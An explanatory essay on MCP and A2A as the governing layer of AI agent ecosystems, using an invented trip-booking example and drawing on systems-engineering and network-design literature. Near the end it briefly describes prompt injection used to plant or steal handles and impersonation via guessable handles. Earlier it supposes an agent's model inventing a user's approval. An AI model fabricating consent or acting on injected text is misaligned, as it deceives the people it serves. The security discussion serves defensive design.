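# MCP and A2A as the governing layer of AI agent ecosystems

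## How MCP and A2A work, and why they are said to govern

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are published rules for the messages that AI agents exchange with other programs. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools. MCP, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, covers messages between an AI application and outside tools or data. A2A, which Google released in April 2025, covers how agents find each other, hand over tasks and return results. Anyone may write a program that follows either protocol and connect it to others without anyone's permission. The result is an open agent ecosystem, in which agents and tools have many independent owners.

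Firms adopt the protocols mainly to save work. They build agents on different models and platforms, and a shared protocol spares them from building a custom connection for every pair, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The protocols are also said to govern because, if every agent has to use the same message format, whoever defines that format seems to have some control over all the messages. Whether that is true depends on what the messages contain and who reads them, so it helps to follow a few of them from start to finish.

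### One trip, five firms

In an invented example, an employee asks her company's agent to arrange a one-night trip from Brussels to Cologne on a budget of 200 euros. The agent has no booking tools, so it delegates the train to a rail agency's agent and the room to a hotel agency's agent, both over A2A. The agencies don't have booking systems either, so the rail agent calls a tool at a ticketing firm and the hotel agent calls a tool at a reservations firm, both over MCP.

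| Firm | Program | Role under A2A | Role under MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's company | company's agent | client | none here |
| Rail agency | rail agent | server | host, with one client |
| Hotel agency | hotel agent | server | host, with one client |
| Ticketing firm | ticket-booking tool | none | server |
| Reservations firm | room-booking tool | none | server |

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop whose inventory agent uses MCP to query the stock database and whose order agent then uses A2A to buy from outside suppliers' agents.

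### From agent to agent

The company's agent first fetches the rail agency's agent card, a file that gives the skills and address of the agency's agent and explains how to log in. Under A2A 1.0 the card sits at a fixed place on the agency's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so any program that knows the domain can find it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide to the protocol, explains that the card lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference, each with an address, a protocol version and one of three message formats. The client uses the first interface it supports, and if it supports none, the two agents can't connect.

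A2A does not specify how the company's agent first learns of the domain. Ghumare notes in the guide's second part that A2A has no standard registry of agents, and a card describes a skill only by name, tags and examples. The company's AI model, or a routing table written by someone at the company, must therefore match "a train to Cologne" to the right agent.

Next, the company's agent sends a message. An A2A message consists of parts, each containing text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The core format has no field for a spending limit, so the budget goes in one of these parts, most likely as a phrase such as "no more than 200 euros". Payment authorization belongs to a separate scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google Cloud and PayPal are developing alongside A2A. The sample messages in Ghumare's guide are labeled `ROLE_USER` although a program sends them, so from the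 message, the company's agent appears to the rail agent to be the user.

The rail agent may simply reply to a small request, but for a booking it opens a task, which is A2A's unit of work. A task has an identifier, a history, a state and eventually one or more results, which the protocol calls artifacts. It starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It pauses as "input required" when the agent needs information, or as "authorization required" when the agent needs a credential or an approval. The final states are "completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected", and sending a message to a task in any of these produces an error. The specification also has a ninth value, "unspecified", which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on tasks defines as an unknown or indeterminate state. The company's agent can track the task by polling for its state, holding a connection open to receive each change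 as it happens, or registering an address to which the rail agent sends updates.

The company's agent receives a card, a task identifier and a succession of states from the rail agent, but not the rail agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This was part of the design early on. Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already described the agents as "potentially opaque". Rival firms probably wouldn't join on other terms. But the company's agent cannot verify over A2A whether the rail agent has taken the limit into account, or from whom it buys, so it can only ask and rely on the answer.

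### From agent to tool

Inside the rail agency, the agent uses the second protocol, MCP, which defines three roles. The host is the AI application, here the rail agent. The server is the program that offers tools or data, here the ticketing firm's. The client is a connector inside the host that links it to exactly one server, so a host with ten servers runs ten clients.

The host holds most of the responsibility. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, the host decides which connections to open, applies consent rules and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This rule is good for the employee's privacy, but it also means that the ticketing firm gets an origin, a destination and a date, and learns nothing about a hotel room on the same budget.

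The booking relies mainly on two messages, both present since the first revision of the Model Context Protocol (2024). The client sends `tools/list` to request the available tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and arguments. The rail agent's model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, which the client invokes with `tools/call`. According to the overview page of the Model Context Protocol, servers can also offer resources (data for the user or the model) and prompts (templates for the user), but the booking needs neither.

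Before July 2026, client and server opened with a handshake and could then keep up a session, so the server had to remember whom it was dealing with. The revision of 28 July 2026 abolished both. According to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), every request now carries its own protocol version, the client's identity and the client's capabilities. In the example, the rail agent's request would look roughly like this:

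```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: book_ticket
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_ticket",
    "arguments": { "from": "Brussels", "to": "Cologne",
                   "max_price_eur": 200 },
    "_meta": { client name, version and capabilities } } }
```

The change was meant to help services scale. A large service runs many copies of its server, and any copy can answer any request because none has to store information from earlier ones. A client can send `server/discover` to learn a server's capabilities beforehand, but doesn't have to. It can also use a stored copy of the tool list. According to a Google post for developers, list results now include how long they stay fresh and whether several users may share them. When a booking takes several calls, the server issues a handle, such as a reservation number,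 and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. MCP itself keeps no record from one call to the next, so adding up the cost of a trip is left to the host, the server or a program in between.

The first two lines of the request are the routing headers. They repeat the method and the tool's name outside the body of the message, where a gateway can read them with little processing. A gateway is a program that sits between agents and tools and can inspect, route, log or refuse their messages. According to the release notes, gateways can now authorize requests on the headers alone. The headers omit the tool's arguments, however, so a gateway that reads only headers can block `book_ticket` altogether but cannot distinguish a 90-euro ticket from a 900-euro one. To do that, it has to read the body and interpret `max_price_eur`, an argument that MCP does not define. The argument exists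 because, in this example, the ticketing firm chose to put it in its tool's description. If the firm had left it out, the request would have had no place for the budget.

### A question in mid-call

Suppose the only seat left is a nonrefundable one at 110 euros, and the ticketing firm wants confirmation before it sells such a ticket. Under earlier revisions, its server would have called back to the client over a connection that both sides held open. In the July revision, the server instead ends the call by returning a result of type `input_required`. This result contains the question and, optionally, a string named `requestState` that holds whatever the server needs to resume. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again under a new message number, with the answer attached and the string unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the official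 Python library, summarizes the pattern as "Return, don't call back." Supabase, a database company, intends to use it so that a person can approve the cost of a new project before the tool creates it.

Because the string passes through the client, a dishonest client could try to alter it. *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, therefore requires servers to treat the string as input from an attacker and to protect it against tampering wherever it affects access or business logic. The page also recommends that servers tie the string to one user and one request and make it expire soon.

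In a chat application, the person who answers such a question uses the host directly. Here the host is the rail agent, and the employee is a customer who works for a different firm, so the question has to move from MCP to A2A. The rail agent sets its A2A task to "input required" and puts the question in the status message. The company's agent shows it to the employee and returns her yes as a new A2A message on the same task. The rail agent then repeats the MCP call with her answer, which works if the string has not expired. The server sells the ticket, and the rail agent attaches it to the task as an artifact and marks the task "completed".

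The ticketing firm cannot tell from the reply whether any of this took place. The specification describes the client as gathering the information "from the user or other sources", and a yes invented by the rail agent's own model would look the same as one from the user.

Meanwhile the hotel agent has found a room for 105 euros, which brings the trip to 215 euros. Every message was well formed, both tasks ended as "completed", and each agency kept to the limit it had received. The trip went over budget because the company's agent gave each agency the full 200 euros as its limit instead of dividing the amount between them.

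### A short history

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began work on MCP in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. Support for remote servers, which tools at other firms depend on, followed in March 2025 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and in June transferred its specification, libraries and developer tools to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. The transfer, announced in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025), had the support of more than 100 companies.

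IBM's Agent Communication Protocol was a significant competitor to A2A for a few months, then merged into it in August 2025. That left A2A as the main candidate for traffic between agents. A2A 1.0, the first stable version, was released in March 2026, and programs written for version 0.3 could not read its messages without a compatibility mode. MCP's stateless revision followed in July 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both projects since 17 August 2026.

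The July revision is still current. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027, with two releases a year from then on. The division between the protocols, with MCP for tools and A2A for agents, may not last many more releases. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists "agentic messaging primitives" among the priorities for MCP, which sounds close to what A2A does.

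### How much use they get

In the newest figures, from November 2026, MCP's lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky reported 5 billion downloads of its software libraries since launch, more than 4.5 billion of them within the past year. Monthly downloads grew almost eightfold in a year, from about 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The monthly figures combine downloads from the public package registries for Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby.

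The July release notes reported close to half a billion downloads a month for a different set of four libraries, which includes Go but not Rust or Ruby. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported over 400 million without naming the languages.

A download is one request for a package from a registry. Automated build systems often fetch the same library every time a developer changes the code, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads. A single download can also end up in a product with millions of users. The series is good evidence that developers install MCP's libraries at a fast-growing rate, but it does not show how many servers are in operation, how many tool calls they receive, or which revision of the protocol they follow. The only figures closer to actual use are those that individual companies report about themselves. Anthropic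 lists over 950 MCP servers in the directory of its assistant Claude and says that millions of people use them every day. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, attributes nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries to agents and credits MCP for it.

MCP is clearly in very wide use, while A2A has wide backing and some large deployments of unknown volume. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organizations in April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and 22,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A star is a bookmark, and an organization can support a standard without running any agents on it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant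 Celia and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat lets assistants start messages and calls over it. Nobody has published a count of A2A tasks.

### Four meanings of "the protocol"

The download figures count library downloads, and the list of organizations counts supporters of a specification. Neither measures how many programs are running. Many claims about what "the protocol" does or prevents also confuse specifications, libraries and running programs, and the confusion matters more there because different people control each of the three.

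The MCP specification marks requirements with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD, and it leaves a good deal open. Its page on tools recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how users interact with tools. Some features are optional extensions outside the core text. They work only if both sides support them, so two programs can both follow MCP and still differ in what they support. Notes on the release candidate of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe how each extension now has its own maintainers and version numbers.

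A library is code that developers install so they don't have to write the message handling themselves. It can also enforce the specification's rules. Ghumare reports that under A2A 0.3 a server tolerated an agent that mixed a quick reply with updates on a task, although the rules kept the two apart, and that since 1.0 the same mixture raises an error at runtime. Libraries also lag behind the specification. A2A's JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze. MCP's maintainers expect such gaps and have decided not to delay a specification release for a late library.

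A deployed program may use an old library, a new one or none. On the day MCP's July revision appeared, Anthropic was still rolling out support for it in its own Claude products. The revision deprecates several older features but keeps them working for at least twelve months. In A2A, a request without a version header counts as version 0.3, and a firm mid-migration can easily be running agents on both the old and new versions.

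Finally, the operator, the firm or person who runs the program, picks the servers to connect, decides whether a confirmation prompt appears, and can switch the whole system off. The A2A specification includes signed agent cards, which let a client detect a forged or altered card, and the Python and JavaScript libraries contain the functions for this. But the company decides whether its agent checks the rail agency's signature before sending an employee's travel plans.

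### Who could have stopped the overspend

None of the five operators in the example was well placed to catch the extra 15 euros. The ticketing firm handled a sale of 110 euros, and the reservations firm handled one of 105. Each agency knew the limit and its own booking. The company's agent eventually had every figure, but it was also the program that made the mistake.

A log would not have helped much at the time either. MCP's July revision standardizes the names of certain tracing fields, so that one record can follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls. But when a request crosses from one agent to another over A2A and continues over MCP, each layer keeps its own records. Builders complain about this gap, according to Ghumare. Five firms would have to pool their logs to reconstruct the request's full path.

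In a conventional IT project, an integrator would choose the five parts, make them work together, test the whole system and take responsibility for it. Nobody did that here. The employee chose one program, that program chose two others, and each agency had chosen its supplier long before. The only thing all the links have in common is that their messages follow the same two sets of published rules, which direct competitors also follow. That is why people look to the protocols to govern the system. But the rules for passing the employee's request from firm to firm had no place for a budget. This leaves open what, if anything, can set rules for a whole system that no party owns.

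## The view that the shared protocol is the control point

One view is that MCP and A2A can govern AI agent ecosystems because their rules are the only thing that all five firms in the trip example share. On this view, the protocols form a control point, a place where someone can set a rule that applies to the interactions passing through it. Engineers developed this reasoning before AI agents existed, for air defenses, road networks and the internet, which they had to assemble from parts that other people owned.

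### Systems made of other people's systems

The classic statement is *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), by the systems engineer Mark Maier. The paper distinguishes systems of systems from other large systems by the independence of their parts, a difference that matters to designers. Each part is operationally independent, meaning it would still do useful work for its own customers if the larger system were broken up. Each part is also managerially independent, because its owner acquires it separately and keeps running it for the owner's own purposes. Size and distance don't matter, so an air defense network on a single warship can qualify, while one that covers hundreds of square miles does not if a single authority buys and commands all of it.

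The trip example passes both tests. The ticketing firm would still sell tickets if there were no agents, and neither the rail agency nor the employee's company can tell it how to run its server.

Maier divides such systems into three types by who, if anyone, directs the whole.

| Type | Who directs the whole | Maier's example | Closest case among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | a central manager, for set purposes | integrated air defense | agents that several departments own and one company directs |
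| Collaborative | a central body that cannot compel anyone | the internet | the groups that write MCP and A2A, with the firms that take part |
| Virtual | nobody, and the members share no agreed purpose | the World Wide Web, national economies | an open agent ecosystem |

An open agent ecosystem belongs in the last row. The protocols' stewards decide what goes into the specifications, but they don't decide what the agents are for. Maier separates the internet from the web on similar grounds. A standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, coordinates the internet's development, whereas websites "choose to obey the standards or not at their own discretion". Maier warns that designers who mistake a virtual system for a collaborative one may meet very unexpected behavior, because the members of a virtual system can turn it to new purposes at any time. Researchers built the web to exchange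 scientific data, and people soon used it for commerce, politics and crime.

The designer of such a system can't redesign its parts, so Maier advises choosing carefully what to control. A designer who tries to control too much will fail for lack of authority, but without enough control the parts won't form a system. He argues that designers should use what influence they have on the interfaces, where the parts meet. When the parts are highly independent, the interfaces are the architecture because "there is nothing else to architect."

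He gives two examples that apply well to agent protocols. The group behind the MPEG video standard specified how to decompress a video stream but deliberately left compression open, so that rival firms could adopt the standard and still compete on compression. MCP similarly specifies how a host calls a tool but leaves open how its model chooses one. In the second example, the developers of an early internet phone program needed no one's permission to release it, but they could not guarantee call quality because the underlying protocols did not limit delay and errors at the same time.

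Put in premises, the case for the protocol as control point runs as follows:

1. The agents and tools have many independent owners, and no party can order a change inside all of them.
2. The agents and tools form one system only through the messages they exchange, and the protocols are all that those exchanges have in common.
3. A rule can cover the whole system only if it sits in something that all the exchanges have in common.
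4. So a rule for the whole system has to be in the protocols.
5. Owners follow the protocols because being connected is worth more to them than compliance costs.
6. So a rule in the protocols takes effect throughout the system.

In an open ecosystem, almost by definition, no one can order a change everywhere. It is harder to defend the claim that the exchanges have only the protocols in common, since many agents may also run on the same few models or pass through the same gateways. Even Maier counts the shared training of human operators as part of a military system's architecture. But the protocols are certainly widely shared. Anthropic calls MCP "the industry standard for connecting AI agents to applications", and although the company has an interest in saying so, the download figures make the claim plausible.

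Maier bases his case for the leverage of interfaces on a pattern in systems that succeeded. He admits that formal experiments are hardly possible, because nobody builds a complex system twice by different methods to compare the results. In his examples, success mainly means that the parts worked together. The internet of the 1990s ran on what he calls a "good intentions" model and was vulnerable to any machine that misbehaved, by accident or on purpose. His argument therefore gives much stronger support for using the protocols to make agents compatible than for using them to make agents safe.

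### Why widely shared layers tend to be thin

If owners follow a protocol because complying is easy, its stewards need to know how much they can ask before owners stop. The hourglass model gives part of the answer. It describes a layered system with many applications at the top, many technologies at the bottom and one narrow shared layer between them. On the internet, the narrow layer is the Internet Protocol. A web browser works over either Wi-Fi or a cable because it reaches both through that protocol. With agents, hosts sit at the top and tools at the bottom, and a host that follows MCP can in principle use any server that also follows it.

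Beck (2019), in *On The Hourglass Model*, turned this picture into a theorem. He treats a specification as a set of logical statements about what a service does. Specification S₁ is weaker than S₂ if S₁ can be derived from S₂, so that whatever S₁ guarantees, S₂ guarantees as well. (Two equivalent specifications each count as weaker than the other, and "strictly weaker" excludes that case.) Beck then defines two sets for any specification S:

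- pre(S) contains every underlying service on which some acceptable program could implement S.
- post(S) contains every application that some acceptable program could build on S.

The theorem states that if S₁ is weaker than S₂, then

pre(S₁) ⊇ pre(S₂) and post(S₁) ⊆ post(S₂).

A weaker specification allows at least as many implementations as a stronger one, but supports at most as many applications. For example, one courier standard might require only delivery, while a stronger one requires delivery within a day. Every courier who meets the stronger standard also meets the weaker one, which may be the only one a courier on a remote island can meet. But any business that can rely on the weaker standard can also rely on the stronger one, and some, such as sellers of fresh fish, need the stronger one.

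A designer wants both sets to be large, but by the theorem, strengthening or weakening the specification cannot enlarge both. Beck's solution is to start with a list of necessary applications, N, and look for a specification that supports everything in N but would not if it were any weaker. He calls such a specification minimally sufficient.

The theorem covers possible implementations, not actual ones, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Beck makes a separate, less formal claim about adoption. He proposes that a shared layer spreads more widely the weaker, simpler and more general it is, and the more tightly it limits the resources that any single request can use. One of his examples is the home router that lets many devices share a single internet address. A program outside the home generally can't start a connection to a device behind the router, which weakens the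 internet's original guarantee that any machine can reach any other. These routers still spread everywhere, and most users never missed being reachable from outside.

### What a compulsory login would cost

MCP's login rules illustrate the trade-off. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification that covers logins, makes authorization optional. It advises servers reached over HTTP to follow its scheme. It advises programs that communicate over standard input and output, as a host does with a server it starts on the same machine, to take their credentials from the environment instead.

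If a server uses the scheme, the client must attach an access token to every HTTP request. The token is a string that proves a login service has granted the client access. The server must check that the token was issued for that server, and it must return an error if the token is invalid or expired.

Let S₁ be the current text, and let S₂ be the same text plus one sentence requiring every server reached over HTTP to refuse any request without a valid token. S₂ contains everything in S₁, so S₁ is the weaker of the two and the theorem applies.

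S₂ supports more applications than S₁ but allows fewer implementations. Under S₂, a company could build an audit tool that ties every remote tool call to an account. Under S₁, the tool would have gaps wherever a server didn't ask for a login. But a free train-timetable server with no user accounts complies with S₁ and not with S₂. To comply with S₂, its owner would have to set up a login service or find one to rely on, publish a file that tells clients where it is, and check a token on every call. Some owners would do this, and others would ignore the rule or leave MCP, but we can't tell from the theorem how many would do each. Beck mentions leaving out authorization, metering and billing as one way to keep a shared layer weak, so he would probably not be surprised that MCP's logins are optional.

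Each added guarantee may reduce adoption, but it doesn't have to. If every remote server already required a login, a rule requiring logins would drive nobody away. It could even attract firms that avoid MCP because they can't count on logins. In Beck's terms, N would have to include those firms' needs, and a specification without compulsory logins would then no longer be sufficient. So the theorem is not an argument against a login rule. Beck adds in a later BLOG@CACM post, *Minimal Sufficiency*, that the preference for weaker specifications holds "only generally", since formal specifications often omit security.

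MCP's maintainers can tighten rules without losing many implementations, at least in small matters. When a user logs in, the login service sends the client a code, and a field called `iss` can name the service that sent it. This lets a client that uses several login services detect a reply from the wrong one. Since July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation notes, clients must check the field whenever it is present. Login services are only advised to send it. If the field is missing, the client must reject the reply if the service has announced that it sends the field, and otherwise carries on. The maintainers expect to make sending the field compulsory in a future revision and encourage services to start now.

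Maier describes the internet's engineers doing much the same, standardizing practices that people already agreed on through use. This method deters few adopters because most participants comply before the rule binds them. It also means the stewards often confirm a practice others already chose, which is a modest form of control.

### Who decides what counts as necessary

Beck's method starts from a list of necessary applications, and he calls the choice of that list the "most directly consequential element" in the design. Whoever makes that choice makes it for other people too. Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, made a broader version of this point in her book *Protocol Politics* (2009). Her own Internet Governance Lab (2019) gives the book's main thesis as the claim that protocols are "political as well as technical artifacts". In its summary of the book, the HKS Student Policy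 Review describes protocols as points of control over global information systems and says that a protocol's content can affect fundamental rights such as privacy and security.

MCP and A2A contain several decisions of this kind. In the trip example, MCP's design keeps the rest of the conversation from the ticketing firm, and A2A lets the rail agency keep its agent's workings from the customer. Each protects one party by limiting what another knows. Logins raise a similar question because MCP's rules allow clients to act on their own behalf. If the rail agent logs in with the agency's account, the token identifies the agency to the ticketing firm but not the traveler. The traveler may welcome that, but a fraud investigator would not. The stewards can't avoid favoring someone, whether they write a rule or leave the matter out.

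Some people in internet engineering disagree with this view of protocols. A draft by ten Oever for a research group on human rights and protocols lists positions that range from "technology is value neutral" to the view that protocols are inherently political. Arguing that the protocol is the control point requires only a middle position, that some design decisions determine who knows what and who bears which risk. The examples above seem enough to establish that, but they don't show that every deployed program follows those decisions, and a political rule can have no effect because people ignore it.

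If protocol design is political anyway, its designers might as well aim for safety on purpose. Chan (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, written with co-authors, proposes what that could involve. The paper's starting point is that changing the behavior of individual agents is useful but doesn't fully settle how agents of different makes will deal with each other and with everyone else. For that, the authors argue, society needs "agent infrastructure", by which they mean technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape what the agents do to their surroundings. They give it three functions:

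- attribution, which links an action or a property to a particular agent, its user or another party
- shaping interactions, for example through protocols that let agents form agreements
- detecting harmful actions and remedying them

In the trip example, attribution would let the ticketing firm trace a purchase through the rail agency's agent to the employee's company. Shaping could include a standard way to state a joint budget and have both agencies accept it. A remedy would give the company a way to cancel the hotel room once the overspend was discovered, and a rule for who pays if the room is nonrefundable. MCP's login scheme covers a small part of attribution, since it identifies an account at one link in the chain.

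Chan and co-authors expect agent infrastructure to be as indispensable to agents as protocols like HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, are to the internet. This is the most ambitious version of the view, but it is broader than the numbered argument requires. Their definition of infrastructure includes technical systems as well as protocols, so a registry of agents or a body that handles complaints could count. The paper supports placing controls outside the agents, but it doesn't imply that the protocol is the only place outside them where controls can go.

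### Where the argument breaks

The interface may govern very little, even if it is the only thing that everyone shares. It governs a matter only if its rules cover that matter and participants face some consequence for ignoring them.

The trip failed because the rules didn't cover a joint budget. Maier foresaw this sort of gap. He expected the decisive standards in future systems to be those that fix the meaning of messages. In his example of a traffic system, a car reports that it is going "from here to there", and every receiver has to understand "here" and "there" in the same way. MCP standardizes the call to a tool but leaves the meaning of `max_price_eur` to whoever wrote the tool. By Maier's reasoning, much of the leverage over agents may lie in shared vocabularies for prices, bookings and permissions, which MCP's core doesn't contain. Its stewards could add them, but each addition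 would make the specification stronger, which by Beck's theorem may lead to fewer implementations.

Even HTTP, one of the most widely shared protocols in existence, has a rule that people ignore. A web server can declare how long a page will stay valid, so that browsers and other programs know when a stored copy is out of date. Beck reports that, in practice, people have generally chosen the ease and savings of not keeping these declarations accurate. As a result, browsers sometimes show stale pages, and users have to reload them. Yet nearly everyone follows HTTP's rules for the form of a request. The likely reason for the difference is that a malformed request gets no useful answer, so the sender has every reason to fix it, while a wrong expiry time causes its author no trouble.

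Login in MCP is only partly self-enforcing. Clients have a reason to comply because a server that demands a token will refuse a client without one. But a server that never demands a token is easier to connect to, and nothing in the exchange pushes its owner to start demanding one. A compulsory login rule would therefore depend on someone else refusing to deal with servers that break it.

The internet had such parties. Maier acknowledges that the Internet Engineering Task Force "has no power to enforce" its standards. Enforcement came only from agreements among the major service providers to refuse traffic that didn't comply. There were few of these providers, and almost all bought equipment from a very small set of manufacturers, so smaller networks had to comply too. The same might work for agents if the firms that run large hosts, directories or gateways chose to do likewise.

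Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* applies much of this reasoning to MCP today. He argues that a popular protocol concentrates both scrutiny and damage because thousands of developers copy the same templates, including their mistakes. He thinks standards reduce risk when they "standardize not only the interface, but the security posture and enforcement surfaces". By enforcement surfaces he means measures such as conformance tests, registries with entry requirements, and lists of approved servers.

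Stanley draws lessons from three precedents: OAuth, software supply chain security, and UPnP. Early versions of OAuth, the login standard on which MCP's own scheme is based, were easy to get wrong and could expose tokens. OAuth improved as the people around it published threat models, retired unsafe patterns and introduced tests that could distinguish a safe implementation from one that only looked good in a demonstration. UPnP, which lets devices on a home network find each other without any setup, assumed that the local network was safe. Devices turned out to be reachable from outside it, and many never received a fix. Cautious operators switched UPnP off, but most people left it on. Both standards were widely shared, so sharing alone can't explain why only OAuth became safer. Two cases are few, and Stanley picked them to make a point, but they show that a shared interface is compatible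 with either outcome. Hosts, registries and companies would have to apply most of the remedies he proposes for MCP, with the specification as their reference.

The numbered argument therefore holds in part. A measure that requires strangers' programs to exchange information, such as an identity, a spending limit or a complaint, needs a common format, and the protocols are the natural place for one. If the protocols lack it, individual firms can agree on a format among themselves, but nobody can count on a stranger's program to use it. The final step, that a rule in the protocols takes effect throughout the system, is not true in general. It holds only for rules that a program can't break and still connect, and for rules that another party is willing to enforce by refusing to deal with programs that break them. A common format also doesn't stop an agent from entering the wrong information.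 If A2A had included a budget field, the company's agent could still have entered 200 euros in both messages. Both agencies would have read the figure correctly, and the trip would still have cost 215 euros.

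## The view that safety must come from the endpoints or from a further layer

A rule about messages cannot stop an agent from putting the wrong number in a well-formed message, so two camps conclude that safety has to come from outside the protocol. One camp looks to the endpoints, meaning the programs that send and receive messages and the people who write and run them. The other wants a further layer of shared rules on top of MCP and A2A to cover what they leave out, such as proof of who built an agent or a way for several agents to reach a decision together. The endpoint camp's argument is older and comes from a paper about computer networks.

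### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark asked which functions a network should perform and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Their main example is a file transfer. A program on computer A reads a file from disk and sends it in packets over the network to computer B, where a second program writes it to disk. The disk at A may return bad data. Either program may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may fail briefly, the network may lose or change a packet, and either computer may crash halfway through.

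Even a network that checked every packet perfectly would remove only one of these threats, so the programs at the two ends would still have to check the file. The paper therefore proposes a single check at the end of the transfer. Computer A keeps a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its own disk and computes the checksum again. If the two numbers differ, the programs start over. The check covers failures at every stage, including ones nobody anticipated.

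"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which a network checked each packet on every hop between the computers that linked its parts. Programmers assumed that this made their transfers safe, but the checks did not cover data while it was being copied inside those computers. One of them had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The fault damaged source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to find the errors by comparing them with old printouts.

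The general claim is that some functions can work "completely and correctly" only with the help of the application at the endpoints. A network may still offer an incomplete version to save time. If each packet arrives intact with probability p, a file of n packets arrives intact with probability pⁿ, so the programs at the endpoints need 1/pⁿ attempts on average to transfer it. When p is 0.999, a file of 1,000 packets takes about 2.7 attempts, and one of 10,000 packets about 22,000. A network that resends lost packets makes the longer transfer practical, but the programs still have to check the copy on the disk.

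In the trip to Cologne, only the employee's company had both the limit and the two prices, so the end-to-end remedy is for the company to ask for quotes, add them up and only then approve the bookings. Neither protocol needs a budget field for this. On this view, rules in the protocols can still be worth having because, like resending packets, they can make failures rarer, but the company still has to check the total itself.

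### Why MCP makes the host responsible

MCP's own specification supports the view that safety must come from the endpoints. Its overview page sets out principles on consent, privacy and the safe use of tools, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This sentence was on the Model Context Protocol website in June 2026, after the maintainers had locked the release candidate for the July revision. *Key Changes* (2026), Model Context Protocol's list of changes in the final version, mentions no change to the security principles.

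Most of the duties fall on the host. It must get the user's explicit consent before exposing the user's data to a server or invoking any tool. It should also distrust a tool's description of its behavior unless the description comes from a trusted server. The overview page states the consent duties with a lower-case "must", which by the page's convention lacks the formal meaning of MUST, and the advice to developers that follows uses only SHOULD. So a host that never asks for consent violates the principles without breaking a formal requirement on that page.

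The host gets these duties because of its position. A server cannot determine from an MCP message whether a person saw and understood a prompt, whereas the host controls what appears on the screen. The host is also the only component with access to all the connections, so only it can keep one server's data away from another. The Model Context Protocol's architecture page adds a practical reason. Its first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build, which leaves the complicated work to the host. There are probably far fewer hosts than servers, so this also concentrates the hardest security work in fewer programs. But one poorly built host can expose its users to every server it connects to.

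This arrangement suits a chat application on the employee's own laptop better than it suits the trip, where the host that calls the ticketing firm is the rail agent, which belongs to a company the employee never chose. Saltzer, Reed and Clark warned that identifying the ends takes some care and depends on the application. The ends of a single ticket sale are the rail agent and the ticketing firm's server, while the ends of the whole trip are the employee and everyone she pays. A host can carry out all its MCP duties for the ticket sale without checking the trip as a whole.

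### What the July 2026 revision moved to developers

Shortly before the July revision came out, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argued in *The New MCP Specification* that it leaves critical security boundaries entirely for developers to build. All three work for Akamai, which sells security products, and their article ends by promoting those products. Kale (2026), drawing on experience of building agent systems on MCP, similarly writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers".

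The main changes behind the claim, as the release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026) and the list of changes describe them, are these:

| Matter | Before the revision | Since the revision | Work left to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between calls | optional session, with an ID in a header | no session; a server can issue a handle | make handles hard to guess and check who sends them |
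| Questions from a server | a request over an open connection | a question inside the reply to a client's call | protect the `requestState` string |
| Broken connections | the client could resume the stream | the client sends the call again as a new request | recognize repeated calls |
| Long-running work | experimental part of the core | optional extension called Tasks | tie each task to a user and limit its cost |
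| Use of the host's AI model by a server, called sampling | available | deprecated, but works for at least a year | arrange access to a model directly |

The dispute centers on handles. Under the old design, an attacker who obtained a session ID could impersonate its user. The revision prevents this by removing session IDs, but handles bring a similar risk. If a server uses predictable reservation numbers as handles and doesn't check who sends them, one customer can open another's booking. Kale adds that an attacker could plant or read a handle through prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction.

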